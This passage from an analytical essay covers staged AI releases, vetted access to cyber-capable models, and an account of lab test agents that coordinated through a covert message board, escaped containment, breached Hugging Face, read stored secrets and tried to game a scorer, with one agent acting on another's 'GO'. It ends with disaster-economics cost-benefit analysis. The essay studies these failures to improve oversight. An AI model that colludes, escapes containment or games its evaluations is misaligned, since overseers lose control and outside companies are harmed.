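If the first stage covers a million sessions, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions will almost certainly show up, but one that occurs once in 100 million has only about a 1% chance of appearing. To be reasonably sure of seeing the rarer fault, the lab would need a first stage of 300 million sessions, which is larger than many companies' entire business. If the full release brought a billion sessions a week, that fault would occur about ten times a week.

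So releasing a model in stages to randomly chosen users catches frequent faults but mostly misses rare ones. The failures that could lead to a catastrophe are probably rare. For example, very few people ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen, and even fewer could use the answer.

Even the table is optimistic, because it assumes that somebody recognises each case as a fault. The flattery in GPT-4o was common, for instance, but the small group that tried the update liked it. If users and staff recognise only one case in ten, the expected number of recognised cases in the second row falls from ten to one, and the chance of catching the fault falls from 99.995% to 63%.

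How often a fault occurs can also change after the first stage. A jailbreak may never come up in a million ordinary sessions, then come up thousands of times on the day someone posts it online.

A lab is more likely to find a fault in its safeguards if it gives the model to people who are looking for one. An expert who spends a week attacking the safeguards may find in a few dozen sessions a fault that ordinary users would run into once in 100 million sessions. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak of Fable 5 only after its public launch, but a stage limited to vetted users can let such researchers test a model before launch.

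### Restricted models for defenders

The largest stages of vetted access so far have involved models that are good at cybersecurity. The software developer O'Shei (2026) writes in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a flaw in a program takes the same reasoning as writing an attack on it. A lab that sells such a model to everyone therefore helps defenders and attackers at the same time. If defenders get it first, they can fix some flaws before attackers have it.

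Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. It kept the model off general sale and offered it through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage. The listed price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

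By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

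The next stage was release to the general public. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. One week later it released Fable 5. Fable's safeguards blocked the dangerous abilities, so the release contradicted that statement less than it seems to. But safety then depended entirely on those safeguards, and Amazon's jailbreak led to the June withdrawal. Since Anthropic had just called the problem unsolved, it might have done better to have a few hundred hostile testers try Fable first.

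Some of Fable's safeguards were also hidden. When a user asked for certain kinds of help with building advanced AI, the system switched to a weaker model without telling them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Hidden safeguards undermine the purpose of a stage, because users can't report a wrongly blocked request if they don't know it was blocked.

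In August Anthropic started giving more customers indirect access to Claude Mythos 5. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a tool that uses the model to scan a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers can't prompt the model themselves, so they can't ask it to write an attack.

Security professionals who need the model itself can apply for one of three tiers of access, which Anthropic introduced in October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The company's models for the general public still block most cybersecurity work. By default, anyone using a Mythos model must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest version costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about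 a third of the April price.

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added higher tiers for people who proved they were defenders (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). Since August it has had two main levels. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models without the outer filters that block cybersecurity requests, though the models themselves still refuse the riskiest ones. Daybreak Red offers models OpenAI has trained to refuse much less.

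OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models at each access level completed advanced requests in a test, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2%, and the Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, 95%. Careful vetting therefore matters far more for Red than for Blue, which is meant for work like reviewing code and investigating break-ins.

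OpenAI controls access to both levels through identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and signed legal statements. Since 1 September individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that stops anyone from logging in with a stolen password alone. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that approval is not automatic and that only approved staff may use the access, and only for internal work.

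In November OpenAI staged access even among its Red customers. It offered its newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a select group of them first and planned to include the rest within weeks, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). Researchers had already used the model to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also used it to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, of which 588 were previously unknown. That was more than five times as many working Linux attacks as GPT-5.6 Sol had produced in a July study. Google has a similar programme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cybersecurity restrictions.

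These figures show that the models find flaws. They are weaker evidence that software has become safer, because a flaw remains open to attackers until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Google did fix a serious flaw in its Chrome browser that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.6-Cyber. But Anthropic said in June that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. In *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, the blogger claudenews (2026) relays Anthropic's later figure of 129,000 verified findings by Glasswing partners and cautions that verified flaws have not necessarily been fixed. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

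Vetted stages only partly pass the funding test. They bring in money. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity will nearly double to $51.3 billion in 2026, and OpenAI sees the market as a way to win business customers. Restricting access also lets labs sell abilities they might otherwise have to withhold. But if nobody could misuse the models, labs would have little reason to turn away paying customers or pay to vet them.

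### Who gets in

Vetting gives labs a lot of power over other companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company without access may be unable to match a competitor that has it.

The early lists favoured large firms. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that had joined its programme by April, and eight of them are banks or other financial firms. O'Shei points out that those firms depend on free, open-source software whose maintainers don't have budgets like theirs. Others may end up using tools on this software that its maintainers can't use themselves.

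Access also depends on an organisation's country. A small number of unnamed Indian organisations got access in June, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. When the US government began to lift its June restrictions, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, although a hospital in India may run the same vulnerable software as one in the US.

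A good reason to start with large firms is that their software has the most users. One repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation can protect more people than repairs by a thousand small companies. This justifies giving early access to the makers of widely used software, but it is a weaker argument for giving it to a bank, which mostly protects itself and its own customers.

The labs have also tried to widen access. OpenAI says these defensive abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and its *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security and offers open-source projects free scans. Both companies let approved security firms build the restricted models into their own products. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes this arrangement for Daybreak.

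Sharing results is probably the best of these remedies, since a clinic that could never pass a security review can still install a patch. Credits help less, because they cover the cost of using the model but not the time a volunteer has to spend reading its reports. Under all of these remedies, the company still decides who gets access, and it may also be selling a competing product. Published criteria and a way to appeal would make its refusals easier to trust.

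### How long a head start lasts

People can still misuse a model when access to it is restricted. A thief might steal a customer's login or the model's weights, or an approved employee might misuse their access. The risk grows as more organisations join the programme. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its account. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 40%, and with 200 it is about 87%.

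Stolen access is much less serious than stolen weights. The lab can watch what a stolen account does and cut it off, which is why the security keys and the 30 days of data matter. It can do neither if someone has the weights. A vetted stage doesn't require giving customers the weights, because they can use the model on servers that the lab or a cloud company controls.

Rivals will build similar models even if nothing leaks. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and that some might release them without safeguards. At least one rival, OpenAI, seems to have built one sooner than that. In Anthropic's own comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a cybersecurity benchmark and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, although the two labs used different tasks. So far OpenAI and Google have also restricted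 their strongest cybersecurity models, but a lab in another country, or one that publishes its weights, might not.

Anthropic described Glasswing as a window of time in which to repair flaws, and never claimed that the restriction would last. Even a short window is useful if the repairs get done. Suppose defenders find 10,000 serious flaws and can repair 1,000 a month. If attackers catch up after six months, 4,000 flaws will still be open. Doubling the rate of repair would fix all 10,000 in five months, while a model that finds twice as many flaws would leave 14,000 open. Money for repairs may therefore do more good at this point than a better model.

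### Before the first stage

Staged access protects people outside the lab, but the lab's own staff and test systems use a model before any customer does. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so limiting customer access could not have prevented the breach. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that OpenAI was still investigating the breach when it released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, though OpenAI said the new model was not involved.

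Labs could treat internal use as a separate stage. Before a newly trained model gets internet access or a large number of agents, someone would have to decide whether its containment is strong enough. The evidence would have to come from smaller tests in isolation, because there would be no customer complaints to learn from yet. OpenAI has moved part of the way towards this by using isolated, hardened environments for two of its tests of whether models can build working attacks. For one of those tests, it also reports strict monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

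This stage would be harder to keep up than the later ones. Staff want the new model for their own work, and every week they wait slows research on its successor. A delay before a public launch at least gives the product team time to fix bugs that customers would notice.

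## OpenAI's Hugging Face breach as a test of routine incident response

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were inside OpenAI's testing system, where the company had to rely on its ordinary alerts, on-call staff and repair procedures. Two accounts published on 26 August show how well those worked. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment.

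### From a missing file to an outage

In May OpenAI was training new research models with reinforcement learning. On 12 May one agent could not open a file it needed, so it asked other agents for the file by leaving a note in the internal repository from which they fetched software. Others found the note and added their own, and the agents came to use the repository as a message board, although OpenAI had intended most of them to work separately. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission.

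A team noticed the board in late May, about two weeks after the first note. That was quick for behaviour nobody expected, but the discovery did not lead to a wider response.

On 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator rights over the repository, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network, giving OpenAI another chance to respond. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the repository as a message board and as a route through the network. On-call staff still let the test continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The alert worked and the diagnosis was largely right, but staff rated the problem's severity too low. OpenAI does not explain the decision. Possibly an attack did not look very alarming because models in ExploitGym are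 told to attack software.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the repository, and it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day, found signs of a full takeover and opened a security incident. They took the repository offline, saved its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. On 6 July OpenAI told the repository's maker about the flaw the agents had used, and on 7 July it resumed its cybersecurity tests.

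By the usual standards of a security team, this was a good repair. It ended the outage, fixed the security flaw and preserved evidence that probably helped investigators reconstruct the events of May and June. The rebuild also cleared the message board as a side effect. But OpenAI admits that the leaders of the response did not know about the board, which two groups of its staff had already seen, and did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. The repair therefore left open why separate agents were cooperating and whether they would do it again.

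Within about a day, early on 8 July, agents regained access to the internet through a different flaw. Later that day, one of them started a new message board. The model behind most of this activity had trained during the weeks when the first board was in use. Clearing that board deleted the messages but could not remove anything the model had learned from them.

### From the restart to disclosure

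Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers but mainly lacked a way to make the automatic scorer accept them as honestly earned. The agents tried to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. This was pointless because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to pass.

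OpenAI's routine process missed the whole attack. The company had monitors that could check an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, early on a Sunday morning in California. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself, and then took control of a research cluster. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, for its most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, they would have paused the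 tests at about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the secrets.

Even then, OpenAI did not know it was looking at the Hugging Face attack. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the intrusion. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, two months before it had a formal process for disclosing such cases.

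Hugging Face's own monitoring did better than OpenAI's. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses AI to pick out real threats from daily security alerts. Its staff removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions within hours. Commercial models refused to help because the records looked like an attack, so the company used an openly available Chinese model on its own servers. The agents had still moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day. But Hugging Face also had an easier problem. Nobody is supposed to be hacking its servers, whereas OpenAI's staff had to distinguish forbidden hacking from hacking they had asked for.

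### The dispute over basic controls

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts believe basic precautions would have prevented incidents like this one. In comments to The Stack, Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, asked why the agents needed a live connection to the repository when a read-only folder could have held the software they needed. He also thought that proper monitoring would have raised an alarm as soon as an agent got out.

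The security engineer Horatau (2026) made a similar argument in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, after OpenAI published its full report. Every agent could reach one shared, network-connected service, which he considers a classic failure to isolate systems. Browser designers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually escape the sandbox where a browser runs untrusted code, so they add further barriers behind it.

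SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* summarises a July panel on which two speakers took the same side. Ciaran Martin called the breach a failure of testing and containment, and Joshua Wright saw no new techniques in it. The full reports, which came out later, mostly support them on containment. For example, OpenAI had given many agents the same credential, and stricter network isolation is near the top of its list of repairs.

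If these experts are right, the breach is a strong argument for investing in safety measures that are also useful in normal times. Separate networks, narrow permissions and fast alerts also protect a lab against thieves and careless employees, so it would pay for them even if its models never misbehaved.

Better test design might have helped too. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Allowing less reasoning on the unsolved tasks would have saved computing power and probably reduced the misconduct. But labs run such tests partly to find out whether a new model can do what earlier ones could not, and limiting its reasoning could hide that.

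OpenAI also wants monitoring designed for misaligned agents, because it blames the breach on fast-growing capabilities as well as weak controls. The July repair is good evidence for this view, since OpenAI's staff fixed a known flaw in the ordinary way and the agents soon found one that nobody had known about.

The agents also influenced each other. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active on the board during the main part of the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. One agent hesitated to run code on an outside company's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A network alarm might record the traffic that followed, but someone would have to read the messages and reasoning to see that one agent was taking orders from another.

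OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident. A fairer test would use an incident its engineers had not seen.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thinks OpenAI is wrong to still treat the problem as mostly prosaic. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, who was on the July panel with Martin and Wright, takes a position between the two sides. He considers the swarm of cooperating agents new but thinks layers of ordinary defences still work if they hold everywhere at once.

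The security experts are probably right about how to protect Hugging Face. Agents with no route to the internet could not have reached it, and a lab can keep a test offline without understanding its agents' motives. But the agents could still have shared ways to cheat inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during the main model's training, and that it had sometimes rewarded them for doing so. Keeping the test offline would have hidden that problem from the outside world without correcting it.

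Isolation is also getting harder. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes using its strongest models to attack its new containment. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate. OpenAI was much better off learning this from its own test than from another company's announcement, but the result shows that relying on isolation alone is risky.

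Monitors that read an agent's reasoning are also useful in routine work, as well as being a precaution against catastrophe. Before the breach, OpenAI used them on most of its internal coding agents, where a dishonest agent can waste an engineer's day, and on many of its main training runs. It did not use them in tests where no customer or colleague depended on the agent's work. OpenAI gives no reason for the gap, but it fits the adoption rule if monitoring had the least routine value in those tests.

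### What OpenAI already had and what it had to build

| Response | Already in place | Built or extended afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the tests | Staff could end a run and block new ones | A tool to find and stop jobs across the company |
| Quarantining the weights | Staff could encrypt them and lock researchers out | Restricted storage for the whole family of models |
| Delaying training | Leaders could pause a run | Stronger evidence of safety before restarting |
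| Monitoring reasoning | Monitors on many training runs and most internal coding | Coverage of tests, with alerts that wake on-call staff |
| Containing agents | Isolated environments with a few permitted connections | Offline environments and independent layers of protection |
| Managing the incident | An incident response plan and on-call staff | Triggers for misaligned behaviour and named decision-makers |

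Most of the existing capacity proved useful once OpenAI understood what had happened. Within the first hours of 20 July, responders had removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and had disabled 311 parts of the repository that served as message boards. By 23 July they believed they had shut down every job using the family of models behind the attack. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it.

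The shutdown was not quite complete. On 29 July, staff found another saved version from the same family still in use. It had little traffic, and OpenAI reports no harm from it. But a full record of running jobs, such as compute accounting provides, should have revealed it on the first day, six days earlier, and in a catastrophe that delay could matter a great deal.

Delaying training was the most expensive part of OpenAI's response. The company paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release, moved staff to security and alignment, and postponed the release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company describes the cost and the research delays as significant. A lab that expects more such incidents should therefore count avoiding these delays among the benefits of containment in normal times.

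The new tools took longer. OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, to 9 November, almost four months after the breach. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It had also extended monitoring to all internal uses in which models have tools (EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) has a summary). Being able to stop a model faster would not have helped on 27 June, because staff could have stopped the test and chose not to.

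The rules about who decides, and on what evidence, may therefore matter more than the switch. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that labs should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would have made someone explain, before the restart on 7 July, why agents had taken over the repository. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company also let in assessors from METR and three other organisations in November. They might question a decision that looks routine to staff.

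### How much one breach can prove

The breach shows that a competent routine response is not always enough. OpenAI had working alerts, people on call and a written plan, and it still restarted the tests two days after discovering that its agents had taken over a server. It also shows that routine capacity can be valuable later, since the same staff, using many of the same procedures, contained the agents once somebody had made the connection.

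The breach can't show how often routine responses succeed. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June, OpenAI would probably never have published a technical report about it, and outsiders wouldn't have known about the success. A fair estimate would also need to include near misses, which labs have little reason to publish.

Most of the evidence about the response also comes from OpenAI. Its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded its safeguards, investigation and planned repairs, so they could not check the parts that matter most here. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They warn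 that Sol made mistakes and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

The case also doesn't settle how to divide a budget between basic security and monitoring for misalignment. Either might have prevented this breach, and OpenAI strengthened both afterwards, so even a year without another breach would not show which one had worked. The next incident may also be harder to notice. These agents tried to fool an automatic scorer, but OpenAI found little sign that they were hiding from people. Staff saw the message board twice before the attack, and they might have missed it if the agents had tried to hide it.

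## Everyday benefits in disaster economics

Towns that pay for flood walls face a similar difficulty, because a year without a flood does not show whether the wall was worth building. *The Triple Dividend of Resilience* (Tanner, Surminski and colleagues, 2015), a report for the World Bank and the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, argues that this puts officials off. They tend to see disaster protection as a gamble that pays only if disaster strikes, with immediate, visible costs and benefits that may come decades later or never. Extreme weather was costing the world $150 billion to $200 billion a year when the report was written. Yet average spending was $7 on relief for every $1 on reducing risk, according to an interim note from the same project, *Unlocking the 'Triple Dividend' of Resilience* (Tanner and Rentschler, 2015).

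Most appraisals of disaster investment had counted only avoided losses. The triple dividend of resilience is the claim that this investment also pays off when no disaster comes, through economic activity unlocked by lower risk and through side benefits.

### The three dividends in real projects

In a World Bank study of earthquake protection in Colombia, analysts estimated the losses avoided by strengthening schools, hospitals and fire stations, allowing for how rarely large earthquakes happen. The average yearly return was as high as 19% for reinforcing the buildings, and 32% if the work also kept them running during an emergency. These figures are averages over many possible futures, so a city that reinforced its schools and then had no earthquake would see none of this return.

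Protection against disasters also unlocks economic activity, though this benefit is less obvious. People who expect a disaster to wipe out what they build will build less, so the threat costs them money even in years when no disaster happens. In Zimbabwe, farmers exposed to risk owned about half as much capital as those who were not. Tanner and colleagues report that caution beforehand accounted for two thirds of the gap and damage for the rest.

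An insurance scheme in Ethiopia tried to reduce that caution. Small-scale farmers earn most of their cover by working on projects that reduce local risks, and the insurer pays them automatically if rainfall drops below a set level. An evaluation found that insured farmers saved more and invested more in oxen, fertiliser and better seed. They gain from those investments even when the rain is good and the insurer pays nothing.

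Side benefits come from the physical asset itself. Tanner and Rentschler describe a rainwater tank and drip irrigation system that protects farmers in the Jamaican village of Lititz against drought, and also raises their yields and reduces soil erosion. Kuala Lumpur's flood tunnel also carries traffic, a side benefit that is easier to measure because drivers pay tolls.

One project can produce all three dividends. Flood defences in the Mexican state of Tabasco helped avoid about $3 billion in losses, equal to 7% of the state's economy, when floods came in 2010. Oil companies that had been leaving continued to invest, and the local government improved parks and streets it had neglected because they kept flooding. Tanner and colleagues put the avoided losses at four times the cost (the interim note had said three). But they also cite a report that the defences worsened flooding in rural areas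 by sending more water there, a harm that would be left out of an appraisal that counted only the state capital's gains.

### How analysts calculate the return

Suppose a town is considering a flood embankment with a road along the top. It would cost $10 million to build and $100,000 a year to maintain, and it would last 30 years. The town has a 4% chance of a serious flood each year. Such a flood would do $15 million of damage, all of which the embankment would prevent. The average avoided loss is therefore 0.04 × $15 million, or $600,000 a year. The town also expects $200,000 a year from businesses that open because they no longer fear floods, and $400,000 a year from shorter journeys.

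Most of these benefits come years after the town has paid for construction. Analysts give later money less weight, a practice called discounting. At a discount rate of 5%, a dollar next year is worth about 95 cents today, and a dollar in 30 years about 23 cents. A benefit of $1 a year for 30 years is worth $15.37 today, so each yearly figure in the table is multiplied by 15.37.

| Hypothetical embankment | Per year | Value today |
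|---|---|---|
| Avoided flood damage | $0.6m | $9.2m |
| New business activity | $0.2m | $3.1m |
| Shorter journeys | $0.4m | $6.1m |
| **All benefits** | **$1.2m** | **$18.4m** |
| Construction | | $10.0m |
| Upkeep | $0.1m | $1.5m |
| **All costs** | | **$11.5m** |

The benefit-cost ratio is the value of the benefits divided by the value of the costs. The embankment's ratio is 0.8 if the town counts only avoided damage, which means it loses money, but 1.6 if the town counts all the benefits.

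The example also shows why a mayor might see the embankment as a gamble. The chance of no serious flood is 85% over a four-year term and still 29% over 30 years. The road and the new businesses bring in $2.4 million during the term whether or not it floods. That doesn't repay the cost, but it gives the mayor a benefit to show voters.

The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls from 1.6 to 1.03 at a discount rate of 10%, and to 1.2 if the yearly chance of a flood is 2% instead of 4%.

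### What researchers have measured

*Generating Multiple Resilience Dividends from Managing Unnatural Disasters in Asia* (Mechler and Hochrainer-Stigler, 2019) collected 65 cost-benefit studies of disaster protection. Only 15 considered benefits beyond avoided losses, and their benefit-cost ratios averaged 6.7, compared with about 5.1 for all 65. If every study was weighted equally, the other 50 would have averaged about 4.6.

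The two averages cover different projects, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of what the everyday benefits are worth. The 15 include weather forecasting in China, straw-bale houses in Nepal and mangrove planting in Vietnam, which might have had unusual ratios even without those benefits. Measuring the value of the everyday benefits properly would require calculating each project's ratio twice, with and without them, as in the embankment example.

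The 6.7 is also hard to reproduce. The ratios Mechler and Hochrainer-Stigler list for the individual studies average about 3, and even the top of each study's range averages only about 5. The lowest is for evacuation shelters and training in El Salvador, whose benefits came to 97% of their costs. The researchers warn that fewer than half of the 15 studies used probabilities to estimate risk, compared with more than 80% of the whole collection.

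*Strengthening the Investment Case for Climate Adaptation*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation World Resources Institute (WRI), examines 320 investments in 12 countries that cost $133 billion in total. They range from food storage in Bangladesh to water management in Brazil. The average return was 27% a year, according to WRI's article about the study, with health projects averaging over 78% and water projects 19%. More than 65% of the benefits that analysts had put a money value on did not depend on a climate disaster, compared with half in the embankment example.

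WRI's best-known figure is that each $1 invested yields more than $10.50 in benefits over ten years. This may be the rate of return in another form, because $1 growing at 26.5% a year becomes $10.50 after ten years. If so, the figure assumes that people reinvest every benefit at the same rate. A $1 project with a 26.5% return and equal annual benefits for ten years would yield only about $2.93 in total. The 27% return is therefore the safer figure to quote, though it also has problems.

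### How far to trust the figures

The WRI figures are mostly forecasts. Planners estimated the benefits when seeking approval, and *Strengthening the Investment Case for Climate Adaptation* acknowledges a lack of complete public data on what projects actually delivered. The older collection relies somewhat less on forecasts, since eight of its 15 broader studies evaluated projects afterwards.

All 320 projects had also won approval from development banks or other climate funders. A project with a poor forecast is less likely to get that far, so the average is a poor guide to the return on a typical proposal. Selection can exaggerate returns even if every planner is honest, because some forecasts will be too high by chance and funders who choose the highest forecasts will tend to pick those. Mechler, Żebrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Positive Externalities in the Polycrisis*, likewise call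 the 15 earlier studies a non-representative sample.

Unlocked activity is the hardest dividend to isolate. Tanner and colleagues list agricultural productivity both as unlocked activity and as a side benefit. In the Jamaican project, a farmer might harvest more because the crops get more water, or because a smaller risk of drought makes it worth buying better seed. An analyst would need to know how much each cause contributed in order to categorize the gain correctly. Mechler and colleagues propose treating unlocked activity as a consequence of the other two dividends, which clarifies cause and effect but doesn't make the activity easier to measure.

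Blurred categories make it easy to count the same benefit twice. Suppose the town estimated its $3.1 million of new business activity from a rise in land prices. Buyers may be paying more only because they expect less flood damage, which the table already includes as avoided losses. If that explains the whole rise, the correct ratio drops from 1.6 to 1.3. Land prices can also rise because a new road shortens journeys. WRI mentions land prices, avoided flood damage and travel time as possible benefits of a single drainage project in Vietnam, so an analyst would have to avoid counting the same gain more than once.

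Appraisals can also understate benefits. WRI found that only 8% of appraisals estimated the full money value of all three dividends, and it concludes that its totals are probably too low. Mechler and colleagues cite a review of 74 World Bank disaster projects in which only three explicitly considered health benefits. But appraisals can leave out harms too. Of the 15 broader studies in the 2019 collection, only two reported harmful side effects, such as fields that became waterlogged behind an embankment.

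The evidence shows that disaster projects can have substantial everyday benefits, but it is too weak to support a general estimate of their size.

### A decade of slow uptake

Mechler and colleagues conclude that it has "remained difficult to motivate sustained investment" in protection, even after a decade in which the idea that it has everyday benefits became widely known. Mechler contributed to the 2015 report and still supports the approach. If officials had held back because protection seemed to pay only in a disaster, showing them the everyday benefits should have led them to invest more. WRI estimates that funding for climate adaptation falls short by up to $359 billion a year. In April 2026, *Macroeconomic case for investing in climate adaptation* (2026), a London School of Economics report, was still setting out reasons for finance ministries to act.

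Uptake has been weak in some places, but it grew at the Asian Development Bank. The number of stand-alone disaster projects the bank started each year stayed at about six or seven between 2004 and 2017. Over the same period, according to Mechler and Hochrainer-Stigler, the number of its ordinary development projects with some disaster protection built in rose from about ten a year in the late 2000s to nearly 100. We would expect this if protection spreads more easily as part of something people already want.

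However, in 2004 the bank had adopted a policy of encouraging its planners to include such protection, which may explain the rise. Much of the growth also came before the term "triple dividend" existed. The figures are counts of projects, so a large irrigation scheme with one small flood drain counts as much as a scheme designed around flood safety.

Mechler and colleagues think uptake has been slow partly because unlocked activity is poorly defined, officials don't know enough about the everyday benefits, and the evidence for those benefits is thin. If they are right, the argument has hardly been tested on officials. Few appraisals value all three dividends, so most officials have never seen a full set of figures for a project they were considering.

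A rival explanation is that the benefits go to people other than those who pay. In the embankment example, drivers, landowners and businesses get most of the $18.4 million. If the town recovers a tenth of that total in taxes, it gets back $1.8 million on a cost of $11.5 million. In a Colombian forest project, WRI values the reduction in greenhouse gases at $1.45 billion, more than the $1.2 billion in avoided losses, but most of the people who benefit from that reduction live outside Colombia.

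Tanner and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but think it may matter less to governments, which are supposed to care about everybody's gains. That is a fair reply, but Tanner and Rentschler observe that the people who bear the costs are usually better at organising opposition than the larger, scattered group that benefits. A landowner who can't build on a flood plain is more likely to go to the council meeting than a driver who saves two minutes a day. Governments can also expect foreign aid after a disaster, which reduces s, the share of the loss that the decision-maker bears in the adoption rule.

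If thin evidence is the main obstacle, better figures should raise investment generally. If the mismatch is the main obstacle, they should help mostly where the payer also collects the benefits. Nobody has compared the two explanations directly, but one finding counts against relying on better figures alone. A 2010 World Bank review, which Mechler and Hochrainer-Stigler cite, found that staff often seemed to carry out cost-benefit analysis only after they had made the key decisions, when a more complete analysis could no longer change them.

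Both explanations are probably partly right. The mismatch seems harder to fix, because a better study can show who benefits from an embankment but can't make them pay for it.

### What applies to a private lab

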